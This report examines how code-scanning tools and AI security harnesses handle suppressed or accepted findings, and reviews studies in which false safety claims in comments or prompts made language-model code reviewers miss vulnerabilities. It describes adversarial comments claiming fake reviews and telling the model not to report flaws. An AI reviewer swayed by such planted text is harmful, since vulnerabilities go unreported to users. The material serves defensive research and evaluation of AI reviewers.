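The incentives behind these exclusions are similar to those behind suppression comments in source code, although the exclusions apply to rules that watch logs rather than scanners that read programs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observe that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when the alarms become a nuisance, but no one is responsible for removing it. Removing it safely requires knowing what it was for and whether the original circumstances still hold.

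### Do suppressions come with a reason?

Developers often don't explain why they suppress a warning, or they give the reason elsewhere. Hu and colleagues note that many commits gave no reason for adding or removing a suppression. For 46 commits with 113 suppressions, they read the code, the commit messages and the related discussions, and sometimes reran Pylint to reproduce the warnings, but they could extract a specific explanation for only 77 of the suppressions.

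Bandit's maintainers use `# nosec` in their own code, and PyCQA's *# nosec with bandit ID doesn't work properly sometimes* includes a commit message that gives their reasons. One is that the program uses an XML library only to generate XML, never to read it. This is a good reason because another person can check it, and it would stop being true if someone later used the library to read a file. An agent that opens only the source file would not see the commit message, but could find it by searching the project's history.

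Palo Alto Networks' *Developer suppressions* tells users to suppress findings only for valid exceptions, such as a false positive or an approved design decision, and to include a clear justification. This advice doesn't show how many users follow it.

Documenting the reason for a suppression also doesn't ensure that anyone will review it later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a rule that detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded all activity by machine accounts and explained why in a comment. The explanation is clear and sensible, but the rule doesn't specify when somebody should check whether Defender still behaves this way.

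### Tools that find stale suppressions

An analyser can find a useless suppression by checking whether it has anything to suppress. OpenJDK's proposal would add this check to the Java compiler. It defines a suppression as unnecessary if, with that type of warning switched on, removing the suppression would produce no new warning in the code it covers. If two nested annotations suppress the same warning, the compiler would treat the inner one as necessary and report the outer one, which encourages developers to suppress warnings in the smallest scope.

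Under the proposal, the compiler should not report a suppression as unnecessary if it might be needed, because a wrong report could make it impossible for a developer to build the program without warnings. The check would also be off by default. Compiler versions differ, so an annotation that is useless in one may still be needed in another.

An analysis for the proposed check found over 400 unnecessary suppressions in the JDK, Java's own development kit. Its author, Archie Cobbs, had many of them removed, but Cobbs (2025) reports in *RFR*, a code review message, that people kept adding new ones and that only a failing build would stop them. OpenJDK approved the check's specification, but the code was still under review in April 2026 (OpenJDK, 2026). Another developer, who used the unfinished check to remove more suppressions, remarked that OpenJDK contributors overlook some unnecessary ones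 even when they know about the problem.

Several other tools can already report useless suppressions. Mypy, which checks types in Python, has an option for this, and Yang and colleagues found it in the configuration of 35.6% of the projects that use Mypy. Pylint's version is off by default, and only 3.2% of Pylint projects had explicitly switched it on. Hu and colleagues knew of no analyser except Pylint that could report useless suppressions, and they wrongly listed Mypy among those that couldn't. JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* describes a similar check for Java and other languages in the company's code editors.

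PVS-Studio, a company that sells a static analyser, reported in *Comments that outlived errors* (March 2026) that 324 of 744 markers in its own code were redundant (44%), as were 270 of 2,215 in the game engine Unreal Engine (12%). It published the figures to introduce a tool that deletes redundant markers. The company says its own figure is high because the analyser has improved and no longer makes many of its old mistakes. This is plausible, but the figures come from the vendor and cover only two projects.

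A marker that does nothing on Linux may still hide a warning on Windows, so the tool deletes a marker only if the reports from all platforms agree that it does nothing. It leaves any surrounding text in place. In one Unreal Engine comment, it removes the marker but keeps the explanation that PVS "believes" a pointer could be null. The analyser no longer raises this warning, but an agent could easily mistake the leftover sentence for a current one.

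PVS-Studio also offers a marker that includes a hash, a short code that the analyser computes from the text of the line. If somebody changes the line, the hash no longer matches and the warning comes back. The warning would return if somebody edited the stock program's request, but not if they moved the stock server to a public address.

None of these checks tests whether the reason for a suppression still holds. The stock program still contains `verify=False`, so Bandit would report B501 if the `# nosec B501` marker were removed. A tool that looks for useless suppressions would therefore not flag the marker, even though the deadline for reviewing the risk passed in June 2025.

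## What do automated security scanners do with suppressed or accepted findings?

A security scan could prompt the invented company to look at SEC-142 again if the scanner still shows weaknesses that someone has suppressed or accepted. Many newer scanners are harnesses around a language model, and they differ a lot in whether they show these weaknesses.

For *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (October 2026), Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic read the source code of 12 open-source harnesses of this kind, each at one fixed version, and ran some of their steps on test files. He was looking for places where ordinary software steps lose real vulnerabilities, however good the model is.

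His results show what can happen but don't measure how often. He chose the 12 tools as illustrations and most closely studied the two he helps maintain, OpenAnt and raptor. The behaviours that matter most for accepted risks are obeying suppression markers and letting an old status override a new finding. For each, he found only one harness where it caused a silent loss. He told all the maintainers about the problems before publication, and they fixed many of them. The fixes he names are in OpenAnt, raptor and a scanner from the car maker Rivian, so other tools may or may not still behave as he describes.

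### Where a finding can disappear

A finding has to survive up to five steps to reach the user, though not every harness has all of them.

1. **Select code.** The harness chooses what to examine. Some comments already matter here. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, for example, removed a file's changes from the text it gave the model if `@generated` appeared anywhere in them, even in handwritten code.
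2. **Analyse.** A static analyser, a model or both look for weaknesses. If the analyser obeys a suppression marker, the harness may have no finding to pass on.
3. **Verify.** A model or a fixed rule checks each candidate again. A comment beside the code can become a reason to dismiss it.
4. **Merge with stored results.** The harness compares the finding with earlier scans and with people's decisions about them. An old "accepted risk" status can win.
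5. **Report.** The harness writes up what is left, often above some minimum severity. If a comment lowered the severity in step 3, the finding can drop out here.

The model can therefore recognise a weakness that the user may never hear about. When a finding is missing next to a comment, the comment isn't necessarily the reason, because three of the harnesses treated a model's reply in the wrong format as "no vulnerability".

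The stock program uses the marker `# nosec B501`, which belongs to Bandit. Semgrep's *Ignore files, folders, and code* lists its markers as `nosemgrep` and the outdated `nosem`, so a harness that runs Semgrep with a rule for unchecked certificates should still flag the line. The comparisons below assume the company wrote `# nosemgrep` instead and kept the rest of the comment.

### Was the loss silent or disclosed?

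Evron uses a two-part test to decide whether a harness reported a lost finding to its user or lost it silently. First, only outputs that the user receives qualify: the report, the pull-request comment, the exit status, and any file that the documentation names as an output. Logs and console messages don't qualify. Second, one of those outputs must either name the lost item or contain a count of skipped items that went up because of it and that a reader can connect to it.

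Here is the test applied to the stock program's certificate finding.

| What the company gets | Result |
|---|---|
| The report lists the finding in `stock.py` as suppressed | Disclosed |
| The pull-request comment omits it, but a documented results file includes it | Disclosed |
| The report counts one suppressed finding, and `stock.py` has the only marker | Disclosed |
| The report shows seven findings where it would have shown eight | Silent |
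| Only the log mentions the suppression | Silent |
| The suppression appears nowhere | Silent |

This test is easy to pass. A results file that nobody opens is enough, and so is a count that leaves out SEC-142 and its deadline. The test also doesn't show whether the finding should have been dropped. A scanner can silently drop a finding that was validly accepted, and then nobody notices when the acceptance stops being valid.

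### Scanners that obey markers and scanners that override them

Cisco's ai-deep-sast runs Semgrep and has a language model triage the results, as Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) describes. The version that Evron read ran Semgrep without `--disable-nosem`, the option that makes Semgrep ignore suppression comments. In his example, the tool flags `return eval(data)`, which executes whatever code `data` contains, but not if `# nosemgrep` comes after it. The tool's reports neither list nor count the suppressed finding.

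The suppression removes the finding without notice, before the model could assess it. If the stock program contained `# nosemgrep`, the company would get the same report for code whose risk acceptance had lapsed as for code that checks its certificates properly.

The open-source harness raptor, which runs Semgrep and GitHub's CodeQL, does pass the option, so the stock program's finding would reach the later steps. A later version was inconsistent, though. Its optional scan for compiler warnings left out any that markers had suppressed, while another part of that version checked for such markers and did not treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. The maintainers have since fixed this inconsistency.

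Overriding every marker also brings back the false positives that developers had already dealt with. A scanner can avoid this without hiding findings by keeping each marked finding and labelling it. Palo Alto Networks' scanner still creates the finding but marks it "Suppressed", which keeps it visible for audits and removes it from the list of work to do.

A label marking a finding as suppressed only helps if the next program reads it. Semgrep can write its results in SARIF, a standard file format for scanner output. Since version 0.61, those files have included suppressed findings with such a label, according to an issue on the code-hosting platform GitLab. In 2022, a user reported on GitHub that findings with this label appeared as ordinary alerts after being uploaded there. A suppression comment could therefore hide a finding in one tool but not in another.

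GitLab's *Document nosemgrep comment behavior in SAST*, another issue, reports that the company's Semgrep-based analyser ignored findings on lines with a matching marker. The manual didn't mention this, so users could easily be unaware of it. The issue proposes that the manual advise against naming a specific rule in the marker, because GitLab doesn't guarantee that rule names stay the same, whereas Bandit advises naming one. Developers using GitLab's analyser must therefore choose between a marker that names no rule, which may hide other weaknesses, and one that names a rule, which may stop working.

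### When a comment counts as evidence

Markers work mechanically, but in the verification step a model reads the comment and weighs it according to the harness's instructions. Evron found three quite different instructions for doing this.

The security consultancy Trail of Bits makes rust-review, a plugin that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses to review Rust programs. *Rust-proof your code with our new Testing Handbook chapter* (Trail of Bits, 2026) announced the plugin. Its instructions for checking for false positives list a validated `SAFETY` comment among the mitigations to look for. The model lowers the severity of a finding in an `unsafe` block by one level if the condition in the comment holds, and leaves it unchanged if the comment is wrong or a mere formality.

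This is more careful than believing the comment. A `SAFETY` comment also gives the model an argument to check, which "accepted risk" doesn't. The weak point is that the model has to judge an argument written by the same person who wrote the code. To check a comment that a pointer is always valid, the model may have to inspect every caller.

The plugin's main report omits findings that the model judges false or that fall below the user's severity filter. These findings remain in a findings folder and a summary file, both listed as outputs in the plugin's README. The omission counts as disclosed under Evron's test, but someone who reads only the main report won't know about it.

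VulnHunter, which Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* presents as a tool for analysing source code from an attacker's perspective, makes the model explicitly check comments before it dismisses anything. Schmalbach, a software developer who read the verifier's prompt, reports in *Capital One’s Security Agent Tries to Disprove Its Own Findings* that the model must try to disprove every candidate finding, record a verdict for each, and cite a file and line whenever it calls one a false positive, and that leaving a candidate out counts as a failure.

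Under these rules, "internal network only" shouldn't be enough to dismiss the stock program's finding, because no file or line supports that claim. But the prompt also gives the historical share of false positives as about 50%, and Schmalbach found no sample or measurement behind that figure. It might make a model more likely to accept a weak excuse.

OpenAI's Codex Security has the strictest rule. It suppresses a finding only if the source code contains evidence against it, and a comment that calls the code safe or validated doesn't count as evidence. Its prompts instruct the model to treat text in the repository as data, not instructions.

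The company could also give OpenAI's tool the stock program's finding as an existing ticket. OpenAI's *Triage a backlog* describes a separate workflow for this, with three verdicts: "confirmed", "not actionable" and "needs review". "Not actionable" requires evidence in the repository, such as an effective guard or an unreachable path. "Needs review" is for cases that depend on missing facts, the environment or company policy. SEC-142 would probably get this verdict, since the source code shows `verify=False` but not where the server is or who accepted the risk. That seems right for a lapsed acceptance, which a person has to decide on.

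Written claims still have some influence on OpenAI's tool. The triage workflow reads `SECURITY.md`, a project's security policy file, to determine which inputs to trust and which parts of the product are out of scope. According to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, `AGENTS.md` can also set trust boundaries and out-of-scope areas. A sentence there about trusting the internal network might influence the tool in a way that the comment in `stock.py` can't.

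Evron read these rules but didn't measure how reliably models follow them. A strict rule about comments also can't help with code the model never receives. The version of Codex Security he studied silently skipped changed files when scanning a pull request if their extension wasn't on a fixed list. OpenAI later removed the script that did this from the project's main branch.

### When an old decision covers new code

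Once a team has accepted a risk or dismissed a false alarm, it doesn't want to discuss the finding again after every scan. Vercel, a web-hosting company, estimates that 10–20% of the findings from its own harness, deepsec, are false. So most scanners store people's decisions and have to work out whether a new finding is the same as an old one.

In the version Evron read, deepsec compared findings only by vulnerability type and title. If both matched a stored finding, it treated the new one as a duplicate and kept the old status, which could be "fixed", "false positive" or "accepted risk". The new finding then didn't appear in the count, the pull-request comment or the exported results, and the scan ended as a success. Evron traced this in the code and didn't report a test run.

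His example is a bug that someone fixes and someone else reintroduces. An accepted risk causes trouble even if nobody ever fixed it. Suppose the company records SEC-142 as accepted in deepsec, and a colleague then adds the payment client to `stock.py`. If both findings get the same type and title, the old acceptance also covers payments, because deepsec doesn't compare the reason, the network or the deadline. If the title were slightly different, the new finding would still be reported, so the result could depend on wording.

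VulnHunter had a cruder version of the problem, despite its careful verifier. Its option for resuming a batch of scans skipped any repository that already had a results file. When Evron ran it on such a repository, it scanned nothing. A company that used this option after adding the payment client would get the previous report.

Commercial tools also differ in how far a decision reaches:

- In CloudBees Unify, new scans don't affect a finding's "Risk Accepted" status, according to CloudBees' *Triage security findings*. A new scan alone would not reopen SEC-142.
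- GitLab's *SAST false positive detection* describes a narrower rule. A dismissed vulnerability stays out of later scans unless someone reintroduces it, which is the case that deepsec missed.
- Endor Labs lets users "snooze" a single finding, or keep an ignore file in the source code that suppresses everything matching its entries.
- In Nethermind's AuditAgent, excluding one finding hides similar findings in all future scans of the repository.

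Nethermind warns users to exclude only findings they have confirmed don't apply. But users can choose "by design" as the reason, which can easily mean that the weakness is real and the team tolerates it. An excluded finding stops counting towards the repository's security score whatever the reason, so accepting a risk improves the score as much as showing that the risk never existed. Anthropic's Claude Security at least records "accepted risk" and "false positive" as different reasons and keeps a history of changes, although the note explaining the decision is optional.

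Semgrep's AI triage goes further and generalises from past decisions. When a developer dismisses a finding and explains why, the tool can turn the explanation into a suggested "memory", which is guidance for judging later findings. Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* explains that security teams can also write memories, for example to cover every finding in a folder of development tools. A memory can apply to a project, a rule or a whole class of vulnerability. In an example from Semgrep's *Imagine zero false positive SAST*, switching on one memory marked 580 of more than 3,000 findings as false positives. Semgrep calls all 580 clear cases. If so, the memory saved a lot of work, but a mistaken memory would mislabel findings just as quickly.

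The AI has little information to help it notice such a mistake. According to Semgrep's advice on writing memories, it can see the rule, the matching code with some surrounding lines, examples from a knowledge base, the memories and earlier fixes. The surrounding lines may well include an accepted-risk comment, but the list doesn't include the risk register or the network layout. If a memory records that the stock program's traffic stays internal, the AI probably can't discover that the server has moved to a public address. According to Semgrep's *Why are some of my findings in Open status*, it can still move a finding it judges false to "Provisionally ignored" without waiting for a person.

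Codex Security comes closest to checking whether an old decision is still valid. According to its README, on Socket's *@openai/codex-security* page for version 0.1.14 (August 2026), users can run a command to mark a finding as a false positive and give a reason, and later scans dismiss a matching finding only if that reason still applies. When users compare two scans, the tool can label a finding "reopened" or "unknown", and it doesn't treat a missing finding as resolved if the later scan didn't cover the code.

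A model can test the README's sample reason, "The route already checks permissions", by reading the route. "Internal network only" is harder to test because the source code doesn't show where the server is. The command is also meant for false positives, and SEC-142 isn't a false positive.

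## Do comments calling code safe or approved change an AI reviewer's verdict?

OpenAI instructs the model in its Codex Security prompts not to treat comments as evidence that code is safe, but a model may not always follow its prompt. Several research teams have measured how claims of safety affect models by giving them the same vulnerable code with and without such a claim.

The two main studies seem to contradict each other, but they counted detections differently and put the claims that code was safe or approved in different places. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) put them in code comments and found almost no effect. A month later, *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) put them in the request to the model and reported that detection fell by as much as 93 percentage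 points.

### One hundred flawed programs with eight kinds of comments

Thornton, a security professional, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long. Each has one known vulnerability, and together they cover 91 types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. He then prepared versions of each program that differ only in their comments.

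| Comments | Programs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Bare code |
| Accurate | 100 | True descriptions, with explicit warnings about the vulnerability |
| Neutral | 100 | General descriptions that don't mention security |
| Misleading | 100 | Subtly wrong descriptions of what the code does |
| Adversarial | 100 | False claims of a security review, invented ticket numbers, and protections said to exist elsewhere |
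| Fake authority | 30 | Detailed approval records with named reviewers |
| Dilution | 30 | Long comments on harmless code and a brief dismissal of the flaw |
| Technical deception | 30 | False safety arguments that cite real standards |

The adversarial comments look much like accepted-risk annotations. One has a ticket number and says that a gateway in front of the program protects it, similar to "SEC-142" and "internal network only" in the invented stock-keeping program. However, the adversarial comment denies the weakness instead of admitting it, and ends with an instruction not to report it.

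Five commercial models reviewed all the versions under three system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before the code. Three models with downloadable weights reviewed only the bare and adversarial versions. Together, the eight models produced 9,366 evaluations. A program scored each answer and counted the vulnerability as detected if the answer contained at least one keyword for that type of flaw.

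The results below compare bare code with code that had adversarial comments, both under the standard system prompt. "Lost" means the model found the flaw in the bare code but missed it with the comments, and "gained" means the reverse.

| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, adversarial comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
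| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

No model's detection rate rose or fell by more than about five percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The more elaborate comments did no better at hiding flaws. Models found 95% to 100% of the flaws in the 30 programs with those comments, though these programs were easier for most models and included none of the difficult Java ones.

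### Five programs lost and two gained

Thornton's p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which compares results for the same program with and without the comments. For example, Sonar Pro, whose detection rate fell the most, gave usable answers to both versions of 75 programs. The result was the same both times for 68 of them, so those programs provide no evidence about the direction of any effect. Of the other seven, Sonar Pro detected the flaw in five only without the comments and in two only with them.

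If the comments had no effect, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as five to two, in either direction, would then occur in 58 of the 128 possible outcomes (p = 0.453). The observed split is therefore not significant by the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't prove that the comments are harmless, because the test could easily miss a real drop of about five points in a single commercial model. Even five losses and no gains would give p = 0.063. The totals are more reassuring. With the standard prompt, the five commercial models together lost 14 detections and gained 13, and all eight models lost 48 and gained 53. These counts aren't fully independent, since the models reviewed the same programs, but if the comments often made models miss flaws, the losses should clearly outnumber the gains.

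Thornton also counted 28 induced misses in the commercial models' reviews of programs with adversarial comments. Half occurred with the standard prompt and half with two prompts designed to improve the review. He ran each combination only once, so some of these misses may be ordinary variation between runs. Chance is least likely to explain the result for a Java program whose authorisation logic spans several steps, because three models missed its flaw once the comments were added.

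The keyword scoring may hide some of the effect. If a comment contains the words "no SQL injection risk", a model that believes it might reply that there is no SQL injection, and the scoring could count this reply as a detection. Only the commented version gives the model those words to repeat, so using the same keywords for both versions would not fully cancel any such bias, although Thornton argues that it does. He checked 74 answers by hand and found one case of this among 14 answers to the more elaborate comments, but 14 answers are too few for a reliable rate.

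### When the reassurance comes with the request

Mitropoulos and colleagues collected files with known vulnerabilities from open-source projects, along with the repaired versions, for a total of 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files. The median file had 707 lines, and the median repair changed only five. The flaws were SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser), and reading or writing outside the bounds of a memory buffer.

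They tested four models released in 2024, chosen partly because they were cheap enough to review large amounts of code. Each model saw every file five times, with a different request each time:

- The neutral request asked for a review.
- Two requests suggested a flaw. In one the user suspected a security issue, and in the other the user stated that the file had a particular type of vulnerability.
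- Two requests suggested that the code was safe. In the mild version, the user believed the code was secure and asked the model to verify this. In the strong version, the user wrote that the code had been reviewed and was free of that type of vulnerability, and added "Please confirm".

The model had to answer yes or no and support a yes with a line number, the vulnerable code and an explanation. The table compares the neutral request with the strong reassurance.

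| Model | "Yes" on vulnerable files, neutral | "Yes" on vulnerable files, reassured | "Yes" on patched files, neutral | Real flaw identified, neutral | Real flaw identified, reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 32.8% | 29.1% |

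The headline drop of 16 to 93 points comes from the "yes" answers on vulnerable files. These are a poor measure of detection because the models also flagged 68% to 97% of the patched files. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes for exactly the same share of vulnerable and patched files, so its answers didn't indicate whether the known flaw was present. The researchers examined 160 of the flags on patched files and found that they often came from superficial pattern matching, though some of the files may have had other flaws. For instance, models objected to a risky function without considering the bounds check that made it safe.

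The researchers therefore compared every "yes" on a vulnerable file with the actual repair and counted only answers that identified the real flaw. By this measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost less than four percentage points. DeepSeek V3 flagged 106 fewer vulnerable files after the reassurance, but it correctly identified only nine fewer flaws, so the other 97 lost answers had been wrong or too vague. The paper marks the losses for both models as highly significant, but applying the type of test it names to these percentages and 247 files gives a p-value of about 0.4 for each.

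The other two models did much worse. GPT-4o-mini went from 77 correct identifications to 8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 49 to 13. The mild reassurance caused most of Claude's drop, lowering its rate to 6.5%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's only to 26.7%. A statement that somebody has already reviewed the code can therefore change a model's verdict even when a user's opinion does not.

Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that reassurance affects models far more than warnings do, because the strong warning made models flag at most 13.6 percentage points more of the patched files. But GPT-4o-mini already flagged 96.8% of those files, so a warning could have added at most 3.2 points for that model. A second study by the team found that adversarial text in a pull request can also mislead AI reviewers.

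### What if an earlier check found the code safe?

An agent may also receive the verdict of an earlier scan, which is more like a triage record than a comment. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. They told the models in the request that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when told "VULNERABLE" than when told "SAFE", but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the repaired ones.

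The same thing happened with most of the other models. The earlier verdict changed how often they raised an alarm, but barely changed how well they told vulnerable code from repaired code. This fits the results for the 2024 models, whose "yes" answers also changed far more than the number of real flaws they identified. GPT 5.2 showed the reverse effect, catching about nine percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when told they were safe. These figures compare a reassuring prompt with an alarming one, so they don't show how much the word "SAFE" alone lowered detection.

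A softer claim, that the code had passed or failed the checks required before merging, reduced Claude's gap to 10 points. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the code. Claude missed 12 flaws only when the code was attributed to a principal security engineer and 15 only when it was attributed to a junior developer. They interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out, although random variation between runs could produce similar numbers.

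Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, ran the best-controlled test. They wrote a static analyser for C and C++ that produces notes about risky operations in a function, such as which checks protect an array access and which are missing. They then gave models the same vulnerable function with either true notes or false assurances about its risky operations. A false assurance might cite line 12 as the check for a negative index, when that line only returns an error code. The model could disprove the assurance by reading the function.

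DeepSeek's chat model detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when their comments were true and 64% when the comments gave false assurances. With false assurances, it missed ten functions it had detected with true comments and detected one it had missed (p = 0.012). Detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven other models. The seven included 2026 models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's chat model was not misled, but it also flagged most of the repaired functions.

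Part of this drop may come from losing a useful warning, because the true notes named the missing check. For DeepSeek's chat model, true notes about the relevant operations raised detection by about six points over no notes, though this gain was not statistically significant. The false assurance by itself may therefore have lowered detection by less than 11 points.

Liu and Gao also tested false alarms by telling models that a repaired function lacked a check that it actually had. These did no harm, and the chat model's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, probably because the alarm made it look for the check and find it. A false assurance gives a model no such reason to look. Because some models flag nearly everything, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts towards what the note claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations.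 Across the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts an average of 16 points more than false alarms did. The size of this difference still depends on how far a model's verdicts can move in each direction, but it is better evidence for the asymmetry than the results for the 2024 models.

### Comments that mislead models in other tasks

Comments can also make models misread what a program does. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on predicting the output of short Python programs. When the researchers added comments that contradicted the code, accuracy fell by about 13 points on average. Misleading messages in print statements, which don't affect the result, lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

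Specific, plausible comments could do more harm than crude ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only six to seven points with the contradictory comments. When a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the program's behaviour, it lost 10 points on machine-written programs and 32 on human-written ones. These results are for models that had to answer immediately, and asking them to reason step by step reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

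Lam and colleagues' task, predicting an output, differs from finding a vulnerability because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. A reviewer can often recognise an unsafe database query from its form alone, whatever the comment beside it says. But some flaws depend on exactly what a value can be at a certain line, and finding those is more like predicting an output.

RepoAudit, an open-source tool that uses a model to audit whole repositories, looks for flaws of this kind. According to the tool's paper, *RepoAudit* (2025), it follows a value from function to function and flags a possible bug if, for example, a null pointer reaches code that tries to use it. It then has the model check whether the program could take that path, and discards the finding if not. A comment about why the code is safe might influence the model at either step.

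In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron tested RepoAudit with a planted safety comment. In one of three runs, RepoAudit dropped a real vulnerability because of the comment, and its report didn't mention the flaw anywhere. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest in any of these studies. Evron ran it at a temperature of 0.7, where answers vary noticeably between runs. The test shows that a comment can still cause a miss with a model from late 2026, but three runs are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

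### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Where the claim was | Code | What counted as detection | Effect of reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Comment | Short programs written for the test | A keyword in the answer | From 4 points lower to 5 points higher |
| Mitropoulos and colleagues | Request | Real files, often long | "Yes", then a manual check | 16 to 93 points lower for "yes", 4 to 28 after the manual check |
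| Shahriar and colleagues | Request | Single real functions | A "vulnerable" verdict | With "SAFE" instead of "VULNERABLE", from 41 points lower to 9 higher |
| Liu and Gao | Analyser notes in the request | Single real functions | A "vulnerable" verdict | Up to 19 points lower than with true notes |

Where the claim appears probably matters most. In the strong reassurance used by Mitropoulos and colleagues, the user asks the model to confirm that the code is free of a flaw, so a model that agrees is partly following instructions. Thornton's instruction was to find vulnerabilities, and the false claim was part of the material under review. He suggests that the comments may have had so little effect because developers have tried to train models to put instructions above other text.

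Thornton and Shahriar et al. both tested Llama 3.3, and the results support this explanation. Adversarial comments lowered the model's detection rate by one point. When the request contained an earlier verdict, the rate differed by 41 points depending on whether that verdict was "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Comments also had little effect on GPT-5.2, but its detection rate differed by 11 to 21 points depending on how Shahriar et al. worded the task or its stakes. The code and scoring also differed between these experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

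Liu and Gao, however, describe a study called ALIBI in which false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code evade AI detectors. Thornton wrote his comments in advance and didn't adjust them to any model, so his results don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The age of the models doesn't fully explain which ones were swayed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small models from 2024, and current models may not be swayed as easily. But Thornton's comments had no clear effect on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which also date from 2024, while claims in the request did affect Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several models from mid-2026.

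Comments probably also sway a model more when the flaw is harder to recognise. Thornton confirmed that ordinary static analysers could detect every flaw in his programs, so most had visible signs that a model could recognise despite the comments. All four models in the 2024 group missed 34 of the real flaws after the strong reassurance. These typically involved a subtle missing check, such as "greater than" where the code needed "greater than or equal to". Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws which require reasoning about the program were 1.3 to 2 times as sensitive to the surrounding text as flaws with a recognisable pattern. The Java program that three of Thornton's models missed also fits this explanation.

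Finally, differences in scoring widened the gap between the two main results. Counting every "yes" exaggerated the loss of real detections in the 2024 models, while counting keywords may have hidden some losses in Thornton's study. After the manual check, the loss for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 was within the range of Thornton's results, but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku still lost far more. Nobody seems to have tested the same claim both as a comment and as part of the request, using the same code, models and scoring, so we don't know how much of the difference each factor explains.

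### Could an honest acceptance change the report instead?

In all these experiments, the reassuring claims about vulnerable code were false, whereas an honest accepted-risk annotation admits the weakness. The closest of Thornton's variants to such an annotation is the accurate comment with an explicit warning. With these comments, the five commercial models found 92% to 96% of the flaws, compared with 89% to 96% in code without comments. An accepted-risk annotation may therefore leave detection intact or even help. But a comment that names the flaw also supplies a keyword for the scoring program to find, and none of the accurate comments recorded a decision to tolerate the flaw.

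Liu and Gao's results suggest a similar possibility. An accepted-risk comment directs the model's attention to the weakness, as their false alarms did, so a reviewer of the stock program might notice `verify=False` every time and still accept "internal network only" as a reason to leave it alone.

Suppose a model reports that the program doesn't check certificates, but that the company has accepted this risk under SEC-142. Existing scoring methods would handle this reply badly. A keyword search would count it as a detection. If the model had to answer yes or no, it might answer no, and researchers would record a miss. Neither score would show whether the model had identified the lapsed review date.

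An annotation could also change the severity rating. The model might still report the missing certificate check but rate it "low" instead of "high". Thornton's scoring would treat the two reports as identical, but a harness that filters by severity could drop the one rated "low".

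## Do coding agents copy insecure code that is already in the repository?

An agent writing the payment client may open the stock program just to see how the company writes clients, and then copy `verify=False` along with the rest of the code.

In November 2026, two research teams published controlled tests of whether coding agents copy insecure code already in the repository, and both found that it happens. A third team had looked for this behavior eleven months earlier and concluded that models resist it.

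### The same task in a secure and an insecure repository

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents two sets of tasks, running each task in repositories that differed only in the security of related code.

In the first set of tasks, the agent writes a new web backend (the server side of an application) in a project that may already contain up to five finished ones. There are 96 tasks, one for each combination of 24 applications and four programming frameworks. The new backend doesn't depend on the existing ones, so they serve only as examples. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing backend, and also ran every task with no existing backends. The weaknesses fall into seven classes, including SQL injection, poorly protected passwords and path traversal, which lets an attacker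 reach files outside the intended folder. A new backend counted as a success only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the prepared attacks.

The second set has 20 pairs of tasks from five real C/C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each task, the researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, a mistake that lets a program read or write outside the memory it should use. The agent had to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project follows a secure pattern in one task of each pair and an insecure pattern in the other. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so.

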